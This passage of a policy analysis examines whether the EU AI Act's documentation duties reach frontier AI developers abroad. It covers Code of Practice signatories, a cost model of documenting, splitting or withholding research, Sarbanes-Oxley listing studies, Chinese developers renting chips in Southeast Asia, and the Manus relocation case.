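The data do not establish Hajdari's claim that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. A company based in Chicago is bound if it sells a covered AI system in Europe, and many of the companies citing the Act probably do business there. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes between a law that applies to foreign companies and a law that foreign governments copy. A company bound by the first kind is simply under EU jurisdiction. To find a voluntary effect, the study would have to separate companies that must comply from those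 that need not, and test whether the second group behaves differently.

Even then, citing a law does not show that a company has changed what it does. A company may mention the Act to warn investors about a legal risk, or to reassure a European client, while its engineers work as before. It may also have adopted the practice years before citing the Act. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, the dataset comes from public disclosures and companies' survey answers, so nobody observed the conduct directly.

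The same dataset gives reasons for doubt. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% of the companies carry out no AI impact assessments. Only 12.4% have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, according to Hajdari, and nearly half of those have not worked out how the review would operate. Companies that cite the Act do better on board oversight and are more open about the data they use. But they may be better governed in general, and a comparison at one point in time cannot show whether the Act caused the difference.

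The sample also includes many companies that use AI without developing advanced models. A bank's policy on automated lending has little bearing on whether an AI laboratory records why its agents dropped an experiment.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Signing the Code of Practice is a more definite act than mentioning the law in an annual report. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter matters most here because it includes a standard form for documenting a model.

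Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories in August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta had declined to sign, and the large Chinese developers were also absent. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), and not the chapter containing the documentation form.

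The companies that stayed out still have a duty to document. xAI has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules, and Meta has to do the same for all the duties that cover its models. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which a non-signatory should explain how its own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code. Under the guidelines, it may also receive more requests for information, so refusing to sign could lead to more paperwork.

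Companies therefore had a practical reason to sign even if they did not intend to change their research. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A signature obtained this way is good evidence that the EU has leverage over developers that sell there, but weak evidence of what they do with projects that never reach Europe.

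The Commission has claimed that the Code's duties extend beyond services offered in Europe. In April 2026 it was in talks with Anthropic about models including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. Landauro (2026), in *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, quotes a Commission spokesman, who said the Code requires signatories to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". If that reading is right, a developer that signs takes on duties for models it has not sold there. But the reading comes from a press statement, and no court has tested it. The duty he described also concerns risks, and a laboratory could assess the risks of an unreleased model without explaining each experiment that led to it.

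Whether a company signs one code is a poor measure of its general attitude to EU rules. Meta refused to sign this Code, but it joined Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in signing the separate code on marking AI-generated content.

### One framework for European and American law

If non-divisibility applies to documentation, we would expect developers to write one set of documents for several laws. Some have started to do this with their safety frameworks, which describe how a company assesses and limits dangers from its models.

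The two laws overlap enough that a developer could practically write one document for both. According to Kodama and Chen, SB 53 and the Code both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and loss of control over a model. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not list, so a framework that includes it has probably drawn on the European rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a joint document could look like. METR based it mainly on the Code's safety chapter, and secondarily on SB 53 and the common elements of companies' existing policies.

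Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and said it would use it to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The announcement listed the risks of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic said the framework also covered harmful manipulation. It did not give a reason for the addition, but the Code is the obvious source.

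xAI's documents show the change more openly. The framework that xAI (2025) issued in December stated that it complied with California's law. The version from xAI (2026), effective June 30, added harmful manipulation and cited the Code in its footnotes. It also said that xAI would carry out a full assessment of systemic risk, a term from the EU Act, at least once a year.

These are signs of a de facto effect. Both companies put a European risk category into a document that readers everywhere can see, and neither wrote a separate public framework for each risk category that only one law covers. California might also be able to enforce a European commitment that a large developer adds to its Californian framework, because SB 53 makes the published framework binding and allows fines of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. It is uncertain whether this would include commitments on manipulation,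 which is outside the catastrophic risks in SB 53.

The laws are only part of the explanation. Anthropic says much of its framework developed from practices it had followed for years, starting with a voluntary policy in 2023, before either law existed. It also says SB 53 formalised practices that responsible laboratories already followed. If legislators in both places borrowed from the same company policies, the frameworks would look alike even without a Brussels effect.

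A safety framework is also very different from a research record. In a framework, a company can commit to testing every new model for dangerous hacking skills and documenting the results, but the framework does not record why agents changed the training data on a particular day. Using one framework across jurisdictions costs little, because the company writes one document and updates it occasionally. A human account of every experiment would add to the cost of every research cycle, and no major developer has announced that it will extend one to research that no law covers.

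### Copying by other governments

The EU could still affect research records abroad if other governments passed similar laws. This would matter most for disclosure, since a regulator with its own law could demand the file that developers already write for Europe.

Few countries have copied the EU AI Act so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru stood out, with two AI laws that echo the European design, although analysts doubted that it had the oversight to make them work. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when its Parliament was prorogued. Privacy Laws & Business reports that legislators in Chile also borrowed significantly from the Act. South Korea may have borrowed its "high-impact" category too. But countries with similar worries can arrive at similar laws independently, and Siegmann and Anderljung warned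 in 2022 that this is hard to distinguish from copying.

More recent assessments are less confident that the Brussels effect extends to AI. *Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was when the EU regulated online shopping and social media. In *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, Almada (2025) concludes that the European approach is neither unavoidable nor a gold standard for other jurisdictions.

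The EU's decision to delay its high-risk duties makes them less attractive for other governments to copy. Siegmann and Anderljung thought these duties had a significant chance of becoming the international standard for responsible AI. A government considering them now has no record of European enforcement to learn from, and local companies can point out that the EU itself decided it needed more time. South Korea's law was in force before the EU's high-risk duties. The delay also raises doubts about the EU's political will to apply strict rules, which is one of Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect.

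The high-risk duties remain law despite the delay. The documentation rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for AI research, have applied since August 2025, and other countries can still copy them. European privacy law also took time to spread, starting with a directive in 1995, more than two decades before the current regulation applied.

In the United States, California is the nearest model for new state laws. Siegmann and Anderljung thought European ideas might reach American law through the states, as they had with privacy. New York's RAISE Act borrowed from California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as quite similar, although New York's requires faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks. Neither state has a close equivalent to the EU's technical file, which includes the reasons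 for key design choices.

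## What a developer can do instead of complying

The EU's technical file describes a finished model, so a developer can obey the Act and still leave most of its experiments unexplained. If the EU also required a readable account of all the research behind any model sold there, including ideas the developer tried and dropped, the California laboratory would have to explain all forty of its overnight experiments. It would then have a reason to consider alternatives to complying.

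### The options

The laboratory could document every experiment in a form that a person can follow, wherever the experiment ran and whatever became of the result. Staff would have one routine to learn, and nobody would have to work out afterwards which experiments had contributed to which product. But the legibility tax would apply to all the laboratory's research.

A developer could instead split its research, documenting only the work that leads to the models it sells in Europe. It would have to keep the two sides apart, because using an idea from the undocumented side in a European model would leave a gap in that model's records. It might get around this by, for example, testing forty changes on the undocumented side and then repeating the two successful ones on the documented side with full records. The records would describe those two runs accurately but omit the other thirty-eight changes.

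Market withholding means not offering a product in a jurisdiction, or offering it late, to avoid that jurisdiction's rules. The laboratory would sell its model in America and Asia as before and give up its European sales, at least for a while.

Moving research out of the EU could avoid a rule triggered by the research itself, but not one triggered by European sales. Siegmann and Anderljung expected research to leave the EU if the Act regulated it directly, regardless of whether it led to a product on the market.

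The laboratory could also deploy the model only internally. That would mean giving up customers everywhere, not just in Europe, but the laboratory could still use the model to speed up its research and could sell a later model.

A developer could also break the rule by selling in Europe with no record, or with one it knows to be incomplete. The expected cost then depends on the size of the fine and the chance that a regulator notices.

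### A simple cost comparison

Six quantities are enough for a rough comparison of full documentation, splitting and withholding. All the money is in billions of dollars a year.

- *k* is the cost of the paperwork, including storage and the staff who write and check the records.
- *t* is the share of research progress that the developer loses by keeping its research understandable.
- *V* is the value to the developer of a year's research progress without the record.
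- *p* is the profit from the regulated market.
- *d* is the extra cost of running a separate documented line.
- *a* is the share of the developer's research that the documented line covers.

Documenting everything costs the paperwork plus the lost progress:

*k* + *tV*.

Splitting adds the cost of the separate line, but only the documented research slows down:

*k* + *d* + *atV*.

Withholding costs *p*. The comparison slightly understates the appeal of splitting because it counts the full paperwork cost for a developer that splits, although that developer would have fewer records to write.

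In an example with invented figures, a developer has *k* = 0.1, *V* = 20, *p* = 4, *d* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.3. It earns $4 billion a year in Europe and values a year of research progress at $20 billion.

| Progress lost (*t*) | Document everything | Split | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.72 | 4 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 30% | 6.1 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 60% | 12.1 | 4.2 | 4 |

The developer does better by splitting than by documenting everything when the progress that splitting saves, (1 − *a*)*tV*, is worth more than *d*. With these numbers, that means 14*t* > 0.5, so the developer splits once *t* passes about 3.6%. If non-divisibility rules out splitting, the developer withholds its product once 0.1 + 20*t* exceeds 4, which happens when *t* passes 19.5%. If it can split, it withholds only once 0.6 + 6*t* exceeds 4, when *t* passes about 57%.

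The earlier example of a research cycle with 90 hours of work and 10 hours of reading suggests how large *t* might be. Keeping the record reduces the number of cycles by 10%. If agents do the work ten times faster and the reading takes as long as before, the reduction is about 53%. In that case, if progress falls in the same proportion as cycles, documenting everything would cost the invented developer about $10.6 billion a year. Splitting would cost just under $3.8 billion, so the developer would stay in Europe, but only narrowly.

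The result depends heavily on *a*, the share of the research that falls in the documented line. If *a* is below 17%, the developer loses less by splitting than by withholding, even if documentation stops all progress on that line. If the law allows the laboratory to repeat only its two successful experiments out of forty, *a* could be about 5%, and the developer would have no reason to leave, but the regulator would learn very little.

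So a legislature might want to prohibit splitting. In the example, a ban would work if *t* is between 3.6% and 19.5%, because the developer would document all its research rather than lose Europe. Above 19.5% it would leave, and the EU would not get even a partial record. The 19.5% limit falls as research becomes more valuable relative to European sales. If *V* doubled to 40 and *p* stayed at 4, a developer that couldn't split would leave at a *t* of just under 10%.

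### What the comparison leaves out

The value of lost progress depends on what rivals do. A laboratory that loses 10% of its progress could lose much more than 10% of the value of its research, because even a short delay can let a rival take the lead. If every competitor kept the same records, their ranking might stay the same and the loss would be smaller.

If a developer withdraws from the EU, a rival can take its European customers and spend the profit on research. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that regulation can raise barriers to entry, which protects the profits of companies already established in the EU. A developer that stays may also be able to charge Europeans more, because they cannot easily move their purchases abroad.

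Reputation probably makes withholding more expensive than *p* implies. A bank with offices in Frankfurt and New York may want one AI supplier for both, and drop one that serves only New York. Splitting can also look bad. Siegmann and Anderljung cite Nestlé, which drew criticism for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and think AI companies might be especially vulnerable to complaints about double standards. But customers are likely to care more about a dangerous product than about an undocumented experiment.

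Liability could make a developer more or less willing to comply. A full record might help the developer show that it took reasonable care, or it might give a claimant the kind of evidence that Getty lacked against Stability AI.

A developer can also delay a release for less than the full year of withholding that the comparison assumes. A three-month delay would cost the hypothetical developer about $1 billion in European profit. In that time it could see how regulators treat its rivals, or use the product's absence to press for an exemption.

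### Products withheld from the EU

Large technology companies have withheld AI products from Europe several times, but mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. In July 2024, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta would not offer EU customers its next or later multimodal models, which handle images, audio or video as well as text. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", which could refer to almost any European law.

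Privacy law is the most likely reason Meta withheld models from Europe. According to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, EU data regulators had said Meta might be breaking privacy law by training models on data from its social networks. The Act is a less likely reason because its duties for general-purpose models were still more than a year away. Those duties would also have covered Meta's large text-only model, which The Decoder reported the company still planned to release in the EU.

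Meta's plan to release the multimodal model in the UK fits the privacy explanation less well, because British data protection law is similar, as ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* points out. Perhaps Meta found the British regulator easier to predict. But the UK also has no equivalent of the AI Act, so worry about the Act may have played some part. Meta continued the policy in 2025, when its licence for the multimodal Llama 4 models gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU.

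Apple's dispute with the EU is about competition law. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to let rival services work with theirs. In June 2026, Apple said it would hold back its new assistant, Siri AI, from iPhones and iPads in the EU. Stan (2026) reported in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple claimed regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying with the law, and that it gave no date for a European release.

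According to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*, Apple wanted 18 months to build an intermediary system that would let rival assistants work safely with users' private data. The Commission's spokesman disputed this, saying Apple had simply asked for an exemption from its interoperability duties for at least that long, and that the decision to withhold Siri AI "is Apple's and Apple's only". Each side's account suited its interests, since Apple wanted looser rules and the Commission did not want Europeans to blame it for a missing feature.

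Apple launched the assistant in September 2026 without EU versions for the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. The Mac was not among the excluded devices. This fits Apple's stated reason, because the Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the Digital Markets Act, but not the Mac's. Concern about documenting the underlying model would have applied to the Mac too. Apple also withheld the assistant in China while it worked through the requirements there.

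Apple kept selling iPhones in the EU, so it lost only the sales that depended on the missing assistant. PhoneArena's figure of nearly 27% for Europe's share of Apple's sales overstates that loss, partly because Apple's "Europe" also includes India, the Middle East and Africa. An AI laboratory that withheld its main model would have much less left to sell.

Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) lists Siri AI, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant, dots, as products that had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU by mid-October 2026. It mentions European rules on data protection, interoperability and AI together, but does not specify which one delayed which product. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports research that attributed the slower arrival of language models to privacy rules.

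No company in these accounts cites the duty to document a general-purpose model as its reason for staying out of the EU. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have kept selling models there since that duty took effect, so writing the current file evidently costs them less than losing the market would. Their choice is weak evidence of how they would respond to a rule that required an account of every experiment, because *t* is probably close to zero for a file written after the work is finished.

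### Projects that never launch

A developer that abandons a project because of a rule usually doesn't announce it. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked for such projects in a public database of AI incidents and in a survey of people who build or manage AI systems. They found 91 incidents in which an organisation had abandoned a system. Legal concerns contributed to 37 or 38 of them (the paper gives both figures), most often concerns about data protection or rules for a particular field, such as housing or hiring.

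The survey results were very different. Respondents described 12 abandoned projects and 5 they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Only one of the 17 involved legal concerns, and that respondent also named all five of the study's other types of problem. Technical difficulties, shortages of money or staff, and company priorities were much more common. The survey had only 28 usable responses, so it can't show how a leading AI laboratory would react to a strict rule. But 85% of the incidents in the database involved systems already in use, which suggests that legal trouble often comes after launch, when outsiders can see the system and complain.

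Chappidi and Singh also cite earlier work in which record-keeping requirements, including those in EU privacy law, discouraged practitioners from building systems that recorded protected data. They call it "regulatory flight" when organisations avoid developing technology in places with stricter rules.

Some projects that seemed to have ended continued elsewhere. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then carried on in Pittsburgh. Chappidi and Singh excluded cases like this from their count of abandoned systems, but a regulator in Tempe would have seen the activity stop.

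### Foreign companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The best measurements of how companies respond to an expensive documentation rule come from finance. The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Chief executives had to certify their companies' accounts, and Section 404 required companies to document and assess the internal controls behind them. The law covered foreign companies listed on American exchanges, but a foreign company could avoid it by listing in London instead.

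Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008), in *Regulation and Bonding*, collected 1,503 foreign listings on American and British exchanges between June 1995 and June 2006. They used 1,021 of them to model how companies chose between the two countries, accounting for each company's size, profits, industry and home country, and for conditions on the exchanges. They then tested whether otherwise similar companies chose differently after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

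On average, companies became about 16% less likely to list in the United States, but the drop was concentrated among small companies. Those choosing between Nasdaq and London's Alternative Investment Market (AIM), an exchange for smaller companies, became about 28% less likely to choose Nasdaq. Companies large enough for the New York Stock Exchange showed no significant change. Companies choosing between Nasdaq and London's Main Market became about 1% more likely to choose Nasdaq.

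Some companies had a reason to want the stricter rules. In a country with weak protection for investors, a controlling shareholder can enrich himself at the expense of the others. If his company lists in America and accepts American law, investors have more reason to trust it with their money. Piotroski and Srinivasan identified companies worth about $36.5 billion that listed in London although their model predicted they would list in America. They also found companies worth about $24.6 billion, nearly all from emerging economies, that listed in America although the model predicted London.

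Foreign companies did not have to comply with Section 404 until financial years ending after July 15, 2006, two weeks after the study's data ended. The study therefore measured reactions to the rest of the Act and to costs that companies expected but did not yet have to pay in full. It also left out companies that avoided America by not listing abroad at all or by listing in a third country.

Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2007), in *Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets?*, were more sceptical that the Act had driven companies away. They studied listings from 1990 to 2005 and found no shortfall due to the Act once they accounted for the kinds of companies seeking to list. They argued that the typical AIM company was too small to have listed in America anyway. They did find a shortfall in America for 2004 and 2005 when they used 1997–2001 as the comparison period, but London's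 was larger.

The two studies agree about large companies, and much of their disagreement about small ones comes from differences in their data. Piotroski and Srinivasan say that the other team had data on only 80 AIM companies, of which 21 could have qualified for Nasdaq. Piotroski and Srinivasan collected records by hand and found that 159 of 303 qualified. Their evidence on small companies is therefore stronger, although they acknowledge that other events in the same period, including Enron's collapse, make it hard to isolate the Act's effect.

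According to *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia*, hundreds of foreign companies already listed in America came under stricter and more expensive rules than they had expected when they listed. Leaving was difficult because a foreign company that took its shares off the exchange generally had to go on reporting to the American regulator unless it had fewer than 300 shareholders in the country. Even so, 96 foreign companies ended their registration in 2002–2005, compared with 22 in the previous twelve years, according to a count that Piotroski and Srinivasan cite.

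The regulator made leaving easier in 2007, and *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2008) examined 59 companies that left within six months. They had grown more slowly than other foreign companies listed in America, and their shares had performed worse. The study found no evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley had hurt them more than the companies that stayed. Its explanation is that companies list in America to raise money for growth, and have less use for the listing once they run out of opportunities to grow. The sample was small and not every test supported this view, but the rush to leave is weaker evidence against the Act than the count of 96 suggests.

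Some American companies escaped the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirements by going private. Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley's *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* compared takeovers of American public companies with takeovers of foreign ones that the Act didn't cover. The results suggest that, in its first year, the Act led small American companies to sell themselves to private buyers. Such a company can carry on much as before without a public company's reporting duties. Similarly, an AI laboratory might keep using a model that it has decided not to sell.

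AI developers probably gain less from accepting strict rules than listed companies do. Investors can read a company's published accounts and pay more for its shares, but customers choosing an AI model cannot read the technical file its developer keeps for regulators.

The finding that large companies stayed is also limited reassurance about large AI developers. Much of the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley was spending on controls and auditors, which resembles *k* in the comparison above and mattered less to a large company than to a small one. The biggest AI developers could pay for their paperwork just as easily. But if the record slows the research itself, the loss *tV* grows with the value of the research, and a developer's size doesn't protect it from that loss.

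## Where frontier laboratories and their computers are, and what it takes to move them

A developer that dislikes a documentation rule can try to move the research somewhere the rule does not apply. Whether that threat is realistic depends on where the laboratory is now and how much of it would have to move.

### A mostly American map

Most frontier developers are American companies run from the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all Delaware corporations with headquarters there. Their main foreign rivals are Chinese, including DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Moonshot in Beijing. The EU has one well-known developer of large general-purpose models, Mistral AI in Paris. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and American laboratories have hired researchers in Zurich, but neither city is in the EU.

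The biggest computers are far from most of the researchers. OpenAI's flagship site is in Abilene, Texas; xAI's is around Memphis, Tennessee; and Amazon built one for Anthropic in rural Indiana. Companies chose these places largely for land and electricity.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) compiled data on about 500 large AI computing clusters. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their data and China about 15%. All other countries, including those in the EU, had the remaining 10% or so. These shares are rough, because the researchers estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's total. Abiri cites a RAND commentary from the same year that puts US AI computing power at about ten times China's, twice the ratio in the cluster data.

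By 2026, a computer's location had become a poor guide to who was using it. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remotely accessed computers could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. For that increase, remote capacity would have to grow by half relative to domestic capacity.

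The AI work that the EU regulates was mostly done outside the EU. A European documentation rule can't drive out laboratories that are somewhere else, though it might discourage a company from opening one in Europe, and Mistral could in principle leave. The question for the EU is whether its rule reaches California and Texas. Driving laboratories away is mainly a risk for the US federal government and individual states, because the United States already has the laboratories.

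### What moves easily and what does not

A trained model is a file that can be sent over a network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to an August 2026 report in the Chinese business magazine Caijing on the growing risks of using Southeast Asian computing power (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*). At one byte per parameter, the model is 2.8 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it to another continent in under 40 minutes. The code is far smaller and would take less time to send.

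The table gives rough times for moving the main parts of a laboratory.

| Part of the laboratory | Time to move | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and code | Hours | Risk of theft |
| An experiment on a rented cluster | A day or less | Finding spare chips |
| Place of incorporation | Weeks or months | Tax, shareholders, laws that look at the parent company |
| Staff | Months or years | Families, visas, rival employers |
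| Data centres | Years | Electricity, construction, export licences for chips |

Many AI researchers have moved abroad individually, usually to study or take a better job. Abiri cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China, and many of them now work elsewhere. But a laboratory that told its whole staff to move to another country would lose many of them to competitors in the city it was leaving.

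Electricity may be harder to replace than people. OpenAI (2025) told the US government that America's lead in AI depends on "chips, data, talent and energy". In another submission, OpenAI said that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. OpenAI was asking for help with building American power plants, so it had a reason to choose an alarming comparison, and capacity overstates what solar and wind farms produce. Still, a developer looking for a gigawatt of power has few countries to choose from, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which is adding capacity fastest.

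### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

The clearest case of AI research moving because of a rule began in October 2022, when the United States started restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers couldn't buy the chips, but data centre operators in nearby countries could, so the developers rented computing time from them.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how the gap arose. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly cover a company that only rented computing time. BIS had also advised that selling computing capacity was outside the export rules, because the seller does not ship anything to the customer (WilmerHale's *US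 Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the advice).

Data centre staff told Caijing that many Chinese developers trained their models abroad, where they could use the best chips, because training needs the most computing power. They ran the models and did other less demanding work in Chinese data centres. Training abroad was legal in most cases, according to Caijing. A company broke American rules if it was on a US blacklist, hid its ownership from the data centre, or smuggled the chips into China.

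In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot of training on a cluster of advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around American controls. In the reply quoted by Caijing, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to politicising technology but did not discuss where Moonshot had trained. Business Standard reports that a former OpenAI researcher claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had used restricted Nvidia chips for their latest models. These accusations are not proof, but Chinese companies certainly do use foreign data centres.

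The data centres took years to build. In the Malaysian state of Johor, the capacity customers had contracted rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, Caijing reports. Not all of this growth was meant to avoid American rules. American and Chinese technology companies pledged billions of dollars to South-east Asia, attracted by land, electricity and growing local markets, according to the Straits Times' *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*.

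American officials tried to close the gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill giving the Commerce Department power over remote access, but the Senate had not acted on it by November. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) said that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, even if the company itself was in Singapore. By early November, Chinese companies expected tighter restrictions and were trying to reserve capacity abroad, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*.

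On November 15, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect four days later. It requires exporters to get a licence before sending these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with a Chinese parent. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also covers chips already installed if the data centre later starts renting them to such customers (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

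BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of renting, which surprised many of the companies doing it. The claim may end up in court. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass the remote access bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power.

Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported on December 1 that Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments. It is too early to say whether Chinese developers will move their training back to China, train less, or split training across clusters small enough to stay under the limit.

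This was regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense, and the companies and their researchers stayed in China throughout. But the companies had a much stronger motive than a documentation rule would give them, because they could not legally get the best chips at home. A developer that has to keep records can still do its experiments, only more slowly.

The American response is more encouraging for anyone drafting a documentation rule. BIS stopped relying on where the chips were and considered who was using them and where the parent company had its headquarters. A legislature could similarly require records from the company that ordered an experiment, wherever the experiment ran. It would still have to find out about the experiment, and it could not withhold Nvidia chips from companies that failed to comply unless it also made record-keeping a condition of chip exports.

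The November rule also makes it riskier for an American laboratory to move its headquarters abroad than to move its experiments. It added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying users with an American headquarters or parent, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. A Californian laboratory could therefore put advanced chips in Malaysia fairly easily. If it moved its headquarters to Singapore, it would lose the exclusion and need the US government's permission for more chips.

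### Whether agents loosen the tie to a place

The forty overnight experiments could run in Malaysia without anyone travelling there. Researchers have long used computers in other places, but with AI agents, more of the research moves along with the computing.

When people did most of the work, the researchers in California designed the experiments, read the results and decided which changes to drop, and only the calculations happened elsewhere. If agents do all of this on a Malaysian cluster, the thirty-eight decisions to drop a change also happen in Malaysia, in so far as they have a location. A law that applied to research carried out in California would once have covered those decisions, but now it might cover only the researcher's request and her approval of the final page.

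It is also easy to find somewhere to run small experiments. If each of the forty runs needs 16 H100 chips for a night, running them all at once takes 640, which is below even the limit that BIS set for Chinese customers. A frontier model's final training run needs far more chips and is much harder to hide or move, but it comes after most of the choices that the required documentation is supposed to explain.

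On the other hand, a laboratory that uses agents for some of its researchers' work needs less of the talent on OpenAI's list and more of the chips and energy, which take years to move. To run the agents abroad, it also has to put their weights on the foreign cluster. If the agents use the laboratory's best unreleased model, the theft of those weights could harm it more than years of paperwork would.

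People still direct the work of AI agents, so a regulator could question the employees in California who set the agents' tasks. But automation could reduce the number of these employees. Moving two thousand researchers abroad would wreck most laboratories, while moving the fifty people who supervise the agents might not. As agents do more, a rule that depends on where the research happens or where most of the staff are is likely to weaken. A rule that applies to the company weakens much less, because the company still owns the results.

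### Manus

The Chinese startup Manus tried to move the company itself. It became famous in 2025 for an AI agent that could carry out tasks such as market research with little help. After the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested, Manus relocated staff to Singapore. It cut its Chinese team to core technical staff and stopped offering its service in China, according to media reports cited in Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* (2026).

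*Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) describes "Singapore-washing", in which founders with Chinese roots move to Singapore to avoid interference from both Beijing and Washington. American rules restrict investment in Chinese AI companies, and China has tried to stop AI founders from taking their businesses abroad. Manus's move to Singapore had little to do with documentation. For a while the practice seemed to work. Manus reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue eight months after launching its product, and on December 29, 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company for a reported $2 billion.

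China then investigated whether the sale broke its laws on exports and technology transfer. On April 27, 2026, the government prohibited the foreign investment and ordered the companies to cancel the deal, although Manus was by then based in Singapore and the buyer was American. According to Lim (2026, *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta*), Chinese officials feared that promising AI companies would leave and take their technology and talent to the United States.

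Meta complied, and by early June it had barred Manus staff from its internal data systems (The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026)). The founders and three earlier investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, bought Manus back at the price Meta had paid. The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup* reports that regulators refused to let new investors join the buyback because they wanted everything returned to its original state. Tencent took over Benchmark's stake and became the largest outside investor.

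But Manus did not go back to being an ordinary Chinese company. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported in June that it had considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. When it raised more than $500 million in October, Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026) still described it as based in Singapore. It was selling a new version of its agent overseas and hiring a team to make products for China. In September, two of its founders, whom China had reportedly stopped from travelling abroad, appeared at its product launch in Singapore.

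Manus stayed in its new location after losing its American owner. China could enforce its decision because it had power over the founders, and probably because Meta did not want a dispute with Beijing over one acquisition. California has no power to stop a founder from leaving, and few people would want it to. The EU has even less power over American laboratories, because their founders and technology were never in Europe.

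A frontier laboratory would also find it harder to leave than Manus did. Manus doesn't train its own base models, so it had no large data centres to replace, and its staff could do most of their work anywhere with an internet connection. Even so, the case shows that a laboratory may not escape its home country's control by moving, because a government that cares enough can treat a company as its own long after it has left.

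### Stem cell research after 2001

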